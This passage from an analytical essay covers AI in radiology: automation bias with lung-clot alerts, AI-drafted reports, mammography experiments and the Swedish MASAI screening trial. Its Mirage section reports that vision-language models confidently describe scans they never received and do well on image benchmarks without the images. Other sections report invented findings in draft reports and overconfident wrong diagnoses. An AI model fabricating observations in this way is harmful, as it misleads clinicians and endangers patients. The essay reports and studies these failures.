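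Even after five years, some radiologists in the hospital system rejected half of the AI's flags and others almost none. Part of this spread must be chance, because most radiologists saw few flags. The median radiologist read 5.4 of these scans a month, or about seven flagged scans a year, so rejecting three or four flags would make a yearly rejection rate of about half. The 44 least busy radiologists read only 300 scans between them and saw fewer than one flag each on average. Women rejected 12% of flags and men 18%, while years of experience made no clear difference.

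The software also recorded how often each radiologist moved the cursor over the flagged image. Radiologists who did so for about 26% of alerts rejected 9% of flags, the lowest rate. Those who hovered least (8% of alerts) and those who hovered most (45%) each rejected about 19%. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that the least engaged radiologists skip the alerts and rely on their own reading, while the most engaged examine the AI's evidence and find reasons to reject it. That is plausible, but a radiologist might equally hover more because she already disagrees. The middle group's low rejection rate is also not a reason to treat it as a model, since agreeing with the AI more often doesn't mean being more accurate.

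### Workload, deaths and cause

After the rollout, the average radiologist read 10.4 of these scans a month, up from 5.3, while the time from order to diagnosis barely changed, from 3.6 hours to 3.7. The AI may have made radiologists more productive, but doctors had been ordering more of these scans for years before it arrived, and the work may have shifted to fewer radiologists. Ten scans a month is also a small part of a radiologist's job. The time from order to diagnosis includes the wait for the scan itself, so it is a poor measure of how long radiologists spent reading.

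Deaths within a year barely changed, going from 11.7% to 11.8% of patients, but deaths within 30 days rose from 4.3% to 5.1%. That rise is about five standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be chance. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues describe mortality as roughly unchanged, which is true only of the one-year figure. I wouldn't blame the AI for the rise in 30-day deaths, because the share of scans from emergency departments grew from 56% to 75% and the later period includes the COVID-19 pandemic. But these changes also make the flat one-year figure weak evidence that the AI was safe.

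Other research on AI for lung clots has found little benefit to patients. AuntMinnie's *ARRS* (2026) describes a Yale comparison of 484 emergency patients with serious clots, some treated before the hospital adopted AI and some after. Report times, time to treatment and length of stay did not differ significantly. A 2023 trial of a similar tool shortened waits but didn't make radiologists more accurate or reduce the share of clots they missed, according to AuntMinnie's *How effective is AI for detecting PE on CTPA studies?*

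Because the rollout was staggered, researchers could in principle measure the AI's effects by comparing sites that had it with sites that didn't in the same months. So far, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues have published only averages from before and after adoption. They plan to estimate the AI's effects using the rollout and the nearly random assignment of patients to radiologists. The rollout may help less than expected, because the three largest sites, which account for 75% of the scans, all adopted the AI within two weeks of each other, a few months before the pandemic.

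### Learning or automation bias

A made-up example shows why the falling rejection rate fits both explanations. Suppose the AI raises 100 flags a year, of which 88 are real clots and 12 are false alarms. In the first year, radiologists reject 30 flags, including all 12 false alarms and 18 real clots. In the second year, they reject only 12. Those 12 are the false alarms if radiologists have learned which flags to believe, but a mixture of false alarms and real clots if they have just become less willing to reject anything.

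| | Real clots rejected | False alarms rejected | False alarms accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 18 | 12 | 0 |
| Second year, after learning | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Second year, with indiscriminate deference | 7 | 5 | 7 |

The rejection rate falls from 30% to 12% either way. Deferring indiscriminately even reduces total errors from 18 to 14, because the AI in this example is usually right. But seven people now get blood thinners for clots they don't have, whereas nobody did in the first year.

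Radiologists kept diagnosing clots in an average of 2 to 3% of the scans with grey markers throughout, which is some evidence against general complacency. If they had stopped searching those scans, they would have found fewer of the clots that the AI missed. Among the most sceptical radiologists, the rejection rate fell at first but then rose from about 30% in the second year to about 50% in the fifth. That doesn't fit a steady increase in deference, though each radiologist had so few flags that the rise may be partly noise.

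The overall share of scans with a clot diagnosis can't show whether radiologists were right to accept more flags, because accepting 18 more of every 100 flags should add about two diagnoses per 100 scans either way. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues saw no discernible change in that share. Other changes may have hidden the increase, or part of the fall in rejections may have come from a change in the flags rather than in the radiologists. The yearly rates are simple averages across sites, so small sites count as much as large ones, and sites that adopted the AI late can't contribute to all five years. Hospital policy and the legal risk of overriding a flag that stays on record could also have reduced rejections.

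Three kinds of data would help to separate learning from automation bias:

- Specialists who don't know what the AI or the radiologist concluded could re-read a random sample of flagged scans from each year, including the accepted ones. Learning predicts that radiologists still reject most false alarms, and automation bias predicts that they reject fewer.
- The hospitals could run the AI on scans from before 2019, to find out how often radiologists disagreed with it when they couldn't see its answer.
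- They could hide the AI's answer on a small random share of current scans, with safeguards, and compare the diagnoses.

Northwell Health, another hospital system, has done something close to the first by having specialist chest radiologists judge the cases in which the AI and the original radiologist disagreed. The trade magazine RT reports that across 32,501 scans, the original radiologist was right in 88.7% of disagreements and the AI in 11.3%. Most of the original radiologists' correct calls were on clots that the AI had missed, 483 in all. The reported figures imply that they were also right about roughly 150 of the 180 AI flags they rejected.

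If overrides were that reliable in the system that Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues studied, giving them up would be a loss. But Northwell's specialists judged only the cases where the radiologist and the AI disagreed, so they never saw the false alarms that radiologists accepted. Automation bias would produce that kind of error.

### Why follow-up scans don't settle who was right

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues also examined follow-up scans. Of 35,896 patients whose first scan had an AI result, 1,375 (3.8%) had another within 30 days. When only the radiologist had found a clot on the first scan, radiologist and AI both found none on 54% of the follow-up scans. When the radiologist had rejected the AI's flag, both found none on 65% and both found a clot on 31%. These percentages are consistent with groups of only about 48 and 26 patients.

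A patient diagnosed with a clot usually gets blood thinners, and the clot may be gone by the second scan, so the 54% figure doesn't show how often the radiologists were wrong in those overrides. Even when the radiologist and the AI had both found a clot the first time, both found one again on only 36% of follow-up scans. When a radiologist had rejected an AI flag, a clot on the second scan doesn't prove the flag was right, because a patient who went home untreated could have developed a new clot since.

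The patients who return are also unusual, because doctors are more likely to order another scan for someone who is getting worse or whose first result left them unsure. The same AI reads the second scan, along with a radiologist who can see its answer, so their agreement isn't an independent check on the first result.

### Experiments with deliberately wrong advice

In an experiment, researchers can choose cases where they know the answer. For the 2023 paper *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image is. Each mammogram came with a rating presented as an AI's, but the researchers had chosen it. The first ten ratings were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

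| Experience | Radiologists | Correct when the "AI" was right | Correct when the "AI" was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience reduced the effect but didn't remove it, even in the most experienced group, who had practised for more than 15 years on average, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). All the readers saw AI suggestions, so the gap between the two columns combines the help from correct suggestions with the harm from wrong ones. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, adds that the figures don't carry over directly to practice, because the AI was simulated and was wrong far more often than a hospital would accept.

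A newer experiment used a real AI and did measure how radiologists performed without it. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, had ten readers from the UK's breast screening programme read 60 mammograms alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI that marked suspicious areas. On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%. Eye-tracking showed that their gaze fixations on those images fell slightly, from 0.47 to 0.44 per second. That change seems too small to explain the whole loss, so the readers may also have looked at the cancers and dismissed them.

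The AI's false alarms had the opposite effect. On the 14 healthy cases that it wrongly marked, the readers' specificity rose from 21% to 39%. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one of these cases, in which the AI scored its marks 10 to 35 out of 100. Six of ten readers raised a false alarm without the AI, and two did with it. Perhaps the low scores reassured them. As in the Dratsch experiment, the mix of cases was artificial, since the AI had missed 14 of the 40 cancers in the set.

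Experiments have had mixed results on how well experience protects a reader from being misled by AI. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulging arteries in the brain. When the AI raised a false alarm, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as clearly normal fell from 63% to 23%. Very experienced readers gave that rating to 63% of scans with or without the false alarm, but there were only 30 readings per group.

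Showing radiologists where the AI detected a problem may help them reject its wrong advice. In Milan, six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms alone, then with an AI, and then with the AI plus heat maps. The researchers secretly shifted 30% of the AI's ratings by one category, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*. A summary of *Evaluating cognitive biases in AI-assisted mammography interpretation* reports that radiologists followed the wrong advice in 36% of those cases without heat maps and about 17% with them. But the radiologists always used the heat maps last, after seeing each mammogram twice, so practice could explain some of the improvement.

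### How radiologists can trust the AI too little and still follow its errors

These results conflict much less than they seem to with the chest X-ray experiment, in which Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists gave the AI only about a quarter of the weight it deserved. Wrong advice misleads anyone who gives it any weight. Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of a finding at 45%, and the AI raises a strong false alarm, with a log-likelihood ratio of 2. With the weights from the chest X-ray experiment, she moves to about 58% and reports a finding that isn't there. The ideal reader, who gives the AI the full weight it deserves, moves to 86% and makes the same error with more confidence.

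So a drop in accuracy when the AI is wrong doesn't show that radiologists trust it too much. To judge that, we also have to count the cases in which they should have followed it and didn't. In the Dratsch experiment, the inexperienced radiologists got roughly 62% of the last 40 mammograms right. They would have got 70% right by copying the supposed AI every time. By that measure, even the group most hurt by wrong advice followed the AI too little, though this doesn't mean radiologists should always copy it.

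The 84% agreement in the hospital doesn't show that radiologists defer to the AI, because two competent readers of the same scan will usually agree anyway. The 30% rejection rate in the first year may well reflect the same underweighting as in the chest X-ray experiment, where participants were also new to the AI. The hospital radiologists then had years to see the AI's findings confirmed, and their tool gave a yes-or-no answer for a single condition, which is easier to learn to judge than a list of probabilities. Their reliance on the AI could have grown a lot without becoming excessive, but it could also have become excessive on the particular scans where the AI tends to be wrong.

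Radiologists also underweight AI advice in live practice. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* gives results from ScreenTrustCAD, a breast-screening trial with 54,991 women in which radiologists discussed flagged mammograms before deciding whom to recall for more tests. They recalled 14.2% of the women flagged by only one radiologist, but 4.6% of those flagged only by the AI. Of the women they recalled, 3.4% of the first group and 22% of the second had cancer. An AI-only flag therefore led to a cancer diagnosis about 1% of the time, twice as often as a single radiologist's flag, although the radiologists were three times as likely to recall a woman after a colleague's flag. Later follow-up is needed to determine whether there were more cancers among the women they didn't recall after an AI-only flag.

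Radiologists can trust the AI too much or too little, so telling them to trust it more, or less, is unlikely to help much. They need to know which of its answers to doubt. Hall (2026), in *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias*, describes a mammography system that gives a reading and shows how reliable that reading is. The system's sensitivity was 93%, but that doesn't measure whether radiologists became better at rejecting its mistakes.

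Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, recommends that radiologists form their own reading before they open the AI's, and write a one-line note whenever the two disagree. After a year, a department would have a record of where its tool fails. The typical radiologist in the lung-clot data had about seven flags a year, so colleagues would have to pool their notes. They would also need to re-read some cases where the radiologist and the AI agreed, because the record would not include AI errors that the radiologist accepted.

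## Reports drafted by AI and edited by radiologists

The lung-clot tool answers one yes-or-no question, and the radiologist still writes the report. A generative model can draft the report from the image and, in some systems, an earlier scan and the reason for the examination. The radiologist then corrects the draft and signs it, much as she would with a trainee's report.

An AI alert concerns one finding, while a draft report covers everything the X-ray could show, including the parts it describes as normal. If the draft mentions a fracture that isn't there, the radiologist knows where to look, but if it omits a real one, she will find it only by reading the whole image herself. Saving time on dictation is therefore harmless, but patients could be harmed if drafts lead radiologists to spend less time looking at the image.

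### Drafts in live use at 12 hospitals

*Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, June 2025) presents results from Northwestern Medicine, a 12-hospital system based in Chicago. The team's model drafts reports on X-rays of any part of the body, typically within three seconds. Between November 2023 and April 2024, a small group of radiologists used its drafts for 11,980 X-rays. The team compared these with as many X-rays that the same radiologists had read before they started using the model.

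The average time per report fell by 15.5%, from 189.2 to 159.8 seconds, with a margin of error of about 21 seconds on the reduction. Radiologists who didn't use the drafts got no faster over the same period, so a general speed-up probably doesn't explain the change. But the study wasn't randomised. Radiologists called up a draft by choosing a template, and they may have done so more often for simple X-rays.

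The radiologists made about 31 word changes per 100 words of AI draft for a typical chest X-ray, and about 63 for other X-rays. Many of these changes may have been stylistic.

Colleagues scored 800 reports without knowing which had started as AI drafts, and found no difference in clinical accuracy. Radiologists also corrected signed reports about equally often, 17 times with drafts and 16 without. This makes a large loss of accuracy unlikely, but a small one could easily have been missed. If 5% of unaided reports contained a serious error, a simple comparison of 400 reports with 400 others would detect a rise to 10% about three times in four, but a rise to 7% only about one time in five.

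Huang and colleagues also tested a program that searched the drafts and raised alerts for unexpected pneumothorax (air around the lung) that needed urgent attention. It was meant to ignore small, harmless cases and patients who had just had chest surgery. The program ran on 97,651 X-rays, but clinicians did not see its alerts. Radiologists had called the clinical team about 33 cases that met the criteria, and the program flagged 24 of them, a sensitivity of 72.7%. With so few cases, the true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 56 to 85%. Specificity was 99.9%, and the program raised only about one alert a day.

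The alerts could save time. The median alert was ready 24 seconds after the X-ray, while the radiologists' calls came after a median of 24.5 minutes. In one case, a patient with a large pneumothorax went home because a preliminary reading had missed it, and the hospital called the patient back six hours later. However, the radiologists' final reports were the reference standard, so the sensitivity figure leaves out any pneumothorax those reports missed.

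### How good the drafts are before anyone edits them

A September 2025 study in the journal *Radiology* by Eui Jin Hwang and colleagues in Seoul tested how many AI drafts could be used unchanged. Seven chest radiologists judged reports on X-rays from 1,539 people, according to ReachMD's *Clinical Validation Of Generative AI For Chest Radiograph Reporting* (2026). The X-rays came from intensive care, an emergency department, health check-ups and a public set of outpatient images. Outside intensive care, where the team could compare the AI with radiologists, the judges accepted 88.4% of the AI's reports and 89.2% of the radiologists' reports with at most minor changes. They would have accepted 66.8% of the AI's reports and 75.7% of the radiologists' without any changes.

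The AI also missed fewer abnormalities than the radiologists but raised more false alarms. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists deem AI x-ray reports clinically acceptable* gives the AI reports a sensitivity of 81.2% for abnormalities that called for referral, against 59.4% for the radiologists' reports. Specificity was 81.0% against 93.6%. If 200 of 1,000 people had such an abnormality, the AI drafts would mention it in 162 of them and raise false alarms about 152 of the others, while radiologists writing alone would mention 119 and raise 51 false alarms. An editor who deleted everything she wouldn't have written herself would lose the AI's extra sensitivity, so she has to remove most of the false alarms while keeping the real findings she would have missed.

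Models also differ greatly from one another. In *Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), three chest radiologists judged reports on 478 emergency patients without knowing who or what had written them. The table shows the share of judgments in which they found an unacceptable and clinically important miss, clear language, or invented content. Invented content means anything that one frontal X-ray couldn't have shown, such as a comparison with an earlier scan.

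| Source of the report | Serious miss | Clear language | Invented content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 13.9% | 78.1% | 0.1% |
| AIRead | 5.3% | 82.9% | 0.3% |
| MedGemma | 16.8% | 69.7% | 5.4% |
| MAIRA-2 | 24.5% | 78.4% | 17.4% |
| MedVersa | 25.9% | 88.4% | 12.3% |
| Lingshu | 43.0% | 88.0% | 11.0% |

AIRead did better than the radiologists, but the comparison may overstate its advantage. One of the paper's authors works for Soombit.ai, which makes AIRead and also made the model in Hwang's study. A national strike by trainee doctors had overloaded the senior radiologists for part of the period. The radiologists' reports also had a median length of five words, so the radiologists may have left out things they saw but thought unimportant.

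An editor cannot judge a model's accuracy by how clear or professional its drafts sound. The model Lingshu wrote some of the clearest reports, but they had the most serious misses and mentioned none of the nine cases of pneumothorax that CT scans had confirmed.

Some errors would remain even after careful editing. In ten patients, CT scans showed tiny nodules scattered through the lungs that neither the radiologists nor any of the models had reported from the X-rays. X-rays show such nodules poorly, so a second look at the same image may not help.

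In an experiment from March 2025, AI drafts cut the time that five radiologists spent on a chest X-ray from 34.2 to 19.8 seconds and improved their reports, according to Health Imaging's *Generative AI increases efficiency, quality of radiology reports*. Radiologists may also change their editing habits as they get used to the drafts. In a September 2025 paper by Eun Kyoung Hong and colleagues, five radiologists approved more drafts without changes as time went on, Radiology Business reports in *Radiologists see significant reduction in reading times with AI-generated reports*. Hong's team suggests that this reflects growing confidence. As with the lung-clot flags, the approval rate alone can't show whether this is deserved trust or automation bias.

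### Whether explanations help radiologists catch errors

A language model can also give reasons for a diagnosis, which might help a radiologist decide whether to accept it. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 101 US radiologists. Each diagnosed the same 20 published cases from a short description and one or two CT or MRI images. Some had no help, and the others saw output from GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, in one of three formats.

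| What the radiologist saw | GPT-4 correct | Gain in accuracy over no help | Wrong diagnoses followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points | 25–31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses, brief reasons | 65% (first choice) | 2.5 points | 63–80% |
| One diagnosis, step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was too large to be easily explained by chance. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists notice when the model was wrong. The last column supports this only in comparison with the ranked list, because radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

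The gain over the bare diagnosis seems instead to have come from the model getting one more case right when it reasoned step by step, and from radiologists accepting correct diagnoses more readily when they saw the reasoning (91 to 94% of the time, against 81 to 90%). When the team kept only the cases in which all three formats were equally right or wrong, the advantage of the reasoning disappeared (radiologists were correct 94.0% of the time with it and 95.8% with the ranked list), though this also removed the cases where the format could matter most. The reasoning still had an advantage in a separate analysis that adjusted for the model's errors. GPT-4 was wrong on only four cases when it gave its reasoning, so the experiment can't show much about how radiologists handle a wrong explanation. GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any of the groups that saw its output, much like the AI systems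 in the prostate and brain-tumour experiments.

A study that Jiyoung Song and colleagues published in August 2026 suggests that good explanations make readers more willing to accept a diagnosis, whether it is right or wrong. Ten readers reviewed 100 chest cases with a language model's suggestions, according to AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration*. When the model's rationales were better, readers rejected fewer correct suggestions but also accepted more wrong ones, with an odds ratio of 1.71 for accepting wrong suggestions. At that ratio, a reader who would otherwise accept 40% of wrong suggestions would accept about 53%.

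In one case, a 50-year-old woman had a lump in her chest wall. The model wrongly suggested synovial sarcoma, a soft-tissue cancer, and described features of the CT scan that seemed to fit. Four of five readers accepted the diagnosis. In another case, three of five readers had the wrong diagnosis until the model correctly suggested mucormycosis, a dangerous fungal infection, and explained how the pattern on the scans supported it. All five then got it right. The readers had no easy way to tell whether a persuasive rationale was helping or misleading them.

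More expert readers were less likely to accept wrong suggestions (odds ratio 0.54), which would lower the same 40% to about 26%. Experience also gave some protection in the mammography experiment with deliberately wrong ratings. This suggests that the least experienced person in a department is a poor choice for editing AI output, even if the task looks like proofreading.

The same study suggests that a language model may depend heavily on radiologists to interpret the images. GPT-5 was right in 76% of cases when it worked from radiologists' written descriptions of the images, while GPT-4o, working from the images themselves, was right in 27%. AuntMinnie's summary attributes the difference to the descriptions, but GPT-5 is also a much stronger model, and the study can't separate the two effects.

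### Explanations of images that the model never received

A model's explanation may not reliably show what it found in the image, which limits the explanation's value as a check. *Mirage*, a March 2026 paper by Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues at Stanford, tested general-purpose models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, on 200 questions about images without supplying any images. A typical question asked what type of fracture was visible in "this chest X-ray". On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time, without indicating that the image was missing. When the team added instructions that are common in AI testing, most models did this 90 to 100% of the time.

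The invented findings tended to indicate disease. When asked 200 times per image type to diagnose a heart tracing, skin photograph or other image that did not exist, Gemini 3 Pro often reported urgent conditions such as a heart attack or melanoma. If an image failed to upload in a hospital, the software could still produce a fluent report of a serious illness.

Models can also do well on image tests without seeing the images. Across six benchmarks, four leading models kept 70 to 80% of their usual accuracy on average when researchers removed the images. The researchers then trained a small text-only language model on the questions and answers from a large chest X-ray benchmark. On new questions from the same benchmark, it beat every leading model they compared it with and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. It had learned patterns in how people write such questions and which answers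 tend to be right.

Models may use the images they receive, and Asadi and colleagues don't claim otherwise, but neither a correct answer nor a detailed explanation proves that a model used the image. A radiologist can still use an explanation as a list of things to check. If it mentions a nodule at the top of the right lung, she can look there, but she shouldn't count the description as further evidence for the nodule, because the model might have written much the same text without the scan.

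Asadi and colleagues suggest testing a system by running it with and without the image, since output that hardly changes can't depend much on what the image shows. *Mirage Probes* (2026) trains simple classifiers on a model's internal activity to recognise answers that don't rest on the image. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (October 2026) gives their accuracy as 45 to 98%, depending on the method and the data. It trains models to decline when an image is missing or wrong. The remaining failures occur mostly when the right and wrong images look alike, which would be a problem in radiology, where one patient's normal chest X-ray looks much like another's.

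### General-purpose models on radiology benchmarks

Hospitals mostly use specialised models to draft reports, but patients and doctors can also show scans to general-purpose chatbots. These have improved quickly on Radiology's Last Exam, a set of difficult cases from a team at Ashoka University in India. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, published in September 2025, found that qualified radiologists diagnosed 83% of 50 cases correctly, trainees 45% and the best model tested, GPT-5, 30%. By 20 November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro had reached 51%, according to *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Singh, 2025).

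The second version has 200 cases and also scores how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. By July 2026 the team had tested 16 models. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest raw accuracy and nearly matched the radiologists, according to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*. On the main score, which takes confidence into account, radiologists got 988.7 of 2,000 points and the best model, Claude Fable 5, got 758.

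The main score gives full points, which works out to 10 per case, for a correct diagnosis made with high confidence, deducts as many for a wrong one, and gives zero for "I don't know". A model that is fully confident every time and right in 120 of the 200 cases gains 1,200 points and loses 800, ending with 400. If it answered "I don't know" in half of the cases it got wrong, it would end with 800 without making any more correct diagnoses. Several models would have scored much better by doing this. Such a model would also be more useful to a radiologist editing its drafts, because she would know which cases she needed to read in full herself.

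Developers have released stronger models since July, so these scores probably understate what general-purpose models can do in December 2026. Specialised models are improving too. In November, *A frontier machine intelligence for human neuroimaging* (Hollon, 2026) presented a model trained on nearly a million brain-imaging studies from routine care. The model beat leading general-purpose models at diagnosis and report writing, and it resisted misleading clinical assumptions better than leading models from OpenAI and Google. This resistance matters for drafting because the note that comes with a scan request is sometimes wrong.

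Benchmarks can also deteriorate. The radiology AI company Harrison.ai built a public test partly on images from MedPix, a US teaching collection that has since closed. *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) reports that only 69 usable cases remain for open-ended questions, too few to compare models fairly. Claude Opus 4.7 came last on those cases, possibly because its answers didn't follow the usual format of a radiology report.

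Even a sound benchmark of this kind covers only part of a radiologist's work. The original RadLE tests diagnosis in cases chosen for their difficulty, but radiologists spend much of their day on normal scans, comparisons with earlier scans and harmless findings that need no follow-up. It also scores models and radiologists working separately. A hospital buying a drafting tool needs to know how many errors remain after a busy radiologist edits the draft. A more accurate model could lead to more errors in the final report if the radiologist checks its drafts less.

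## Breast screening in Sweden with one radiologist instead of two for most women

Most research on AI advice and drafts measures the quality of radiologists' reports, not whether patients fare better. Breast screening allows a stronger test because programmes invite the same healthy women back every year or two, and cancer registries record the cancers that doctors diagnose in between. In Sweden, researchers running the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to the usual two radiologists or to a system in which AI sent most mammograms to only one. The AI group needed 44% fewer readings, and its radiologists found 29% more cancers, but it is less clear how much the women benefited.

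### Computer-aided detection before deep learning

Software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms, known as computer-aided detection (CAD), is much older than today's neural networks, and its record in the US is poor. The Food and Drug Administration first approved CAD in 1998. Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans, was paying for it by 2002, and by 2008 radiologists used it on 74% of mammograms, according to *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging*.

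That review also describes a study by Fenton and colleagues, who found that CAD made radiologists less accurate overall. Seven of the study's 43 facilities adopted it between 1998 and 2002. The share of women they recalled for more tests rose from 10.1% to 13.2%, but they still found about 4.2 cancers per 1,000 mammograms. According to *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023), radiologists did find about a third more in situ cancers, though that rise could be due to chance. In situ cancers are abnormal cells that haven't spread into the surrounding tissue, and some never would. Detection of invasive cancers, which can spread, didn't rise.

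Lehman, Wellman and Buist (2015), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, studied the same question with newer equipment and more data. They compared about 496,000 mammograms that radiologists had read with CAD and 130,000 read without it. The ASCO Post reports that sensitivity and specificity did not differ, and that detection again increased only for in situ cancers.

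A randomised trial, *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography*, had meanwhile concluded that one reader with CAD could be an alternative to two readers. This doesn't contradict the American results, because US radiologists usually read mammograms alone, so CAD didn't replace a second reader there. But the difference in results is a reason not to assume that a good trial result will hold wherever hospitals install the software.

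### How the Swedish trial worked

Between April 2021 and December 2022, 106,106 women came for screening at four sites in southwest Sweden, and only 172 declined to take part. Most were aged 40 to 74 and came for routine screening. After each mammogram, a computer assigned the woman to a group at random. She and the radiographer who took the images didn't know which group it was, but the radiologists did. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, describe what happened in the AI group:

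1. A commercial AI system called Transpara gave the mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10.
2. One radiologist read it if the score was 1 to 9, and two did if the score was 10.
3. The radiologist could see the score from the start. If it was 8 or higher, she first read the images unmarked and then switched on marks around the suspicious areas.
4. The system flagged roughly the riskiest 1% of mammograms. Radiologists had instructions to recall these women unless the alarm was obviously false.
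5. A radiologist could refer a difficult case to a consensus meeting, where two radiologists decided together.

In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI, with the same option of a consensus meeting. Sixteen radiologists took part. Before each session, they rolled a die to decide which group's mammograms to read. This kept the best readers from clustering in one group. Only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read alone.

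The scores separated the women sharply. Lång and colleagues published the breakdown for the first 40,000 or so in the AI group:

| AI's score | Women | Cancers found at screening | Mammograms per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 6 | about 5,080 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

Under ordinary double reading, the second radiologist spends most of her time on mammograms like those in the first row, but in MASAI she read only those in the last row.

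### Readings and results

Radiologists do about 44% fewer readings with AI. Without it, two radiologists read every mammogram, which makes 2,000 readings for 1,000 women. About 37 of the women also need a consensus meeting, which counts as two more readings each, for a total of about 2,075. With AI, one radiologist reads every mammogram, and a second reads those of the 72 women with a score of 10 and the seven whose mammograms the AI failed to score, which makes 1,079 readings. Consensus meetings for 38 women bring the total to about 1,155.

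That is a count of readings, and the team didn't measure how long they took. A radiologist who looks at the images twice, first without marks and then with them, may take longer. Assuming a radiologist reads 50 mammograms an hour, Lång and colleagues estimate that screening the first 80,000 women took 4.6 fewer months of one radiologist's working time than if the AI group had needed as many readings as the control group.

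The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years if the woman has no later round. They tend to be more dangerous than cancers found at screening. Gommers, Hernström and Josefsson published the result in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*. The table combines it with earlier figures from Hernström and colleagues.

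| | AI-supported screening | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists in the AI group found 76 more cancers and raised only seven more false alarms. Older computer-aided detection (CAD) software had led to many more false alarms and few, if any, additional cancers found. The Swedish arrangement saved radiologists' time without finding fewer cancers.

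### Why the 12% fall in interval cancers is weak evidence

The Lancet announced in a press release, reprinted by ecancer as *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), that AI-supported screening cuts later cancer diagnoses by 12%. There were 82 interval cancers with AI support and 93 without, a difference of 11 among more than 100,000 women. If the AI made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least that large about 41% of the time.

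The MASAI team designed the trial to test non-inferiority, meaning whether the new method could be worse than the old one by more than a set margin, rather than whether it was better. This design makes sense when the new method has another advantage, such as saving work. The team set the margin at 20% more interval cancers. The rate in the AI group was 0.88 times the rate in the control group, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the data were compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. Because 18% is below the 20% margin, the AI-supported method met the criterion for non-inferiority.

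The trial narrowly passed its test for non-inferiority. By the usual formula, 84 interval cancers in the AI group instead of 82 would have pushed the upper limit of the confidence interval above 20%. Two more cancers would hardly have changed the evidence, so the confidence interval matters more than the label "non-inferior". According to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, the effect lies between 0.70 fewer and 0.28 more interval cancers per 1,000 women. A programme short of radiologists might well accept that risk, especially since the best estimate favours AI. Gommers and colleagues wrote that the trial was "not powered to show superiority" (quoted in Hall, 2026, *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact in Reducing*).

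The press release also reported larger reductions in the more worrying interval cancers, with 16% fewer invasive ones (75 against 89), 21% fewer large ones (38 against 48) and 27% fewer aggressive subtypes (43 against 59). These counts include some of the same women, so they aren't three separate pieces of evidence. Even the largest gap, in aggressive subtypes, is only about 1.6 standard errors, which chance could produce fairly easily.

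A real fall of 12% would still be plausible. Lång and colleagues cite estimates that 20 to 30% of interval cancers were already highly suspicious on the previous mammogram, so better reading could in principle prevent up to about that share. Many of the others are beyond any reader. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists went back to the earlier images of 46 women with interval cancers. They judged that 17% of the cancers had been missed and that 41% had left no visible sign. (Tomosynthesis is a form of mammography that builds up a layered, three-dimensional image.)

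### Extra cancers and overdiagnosis

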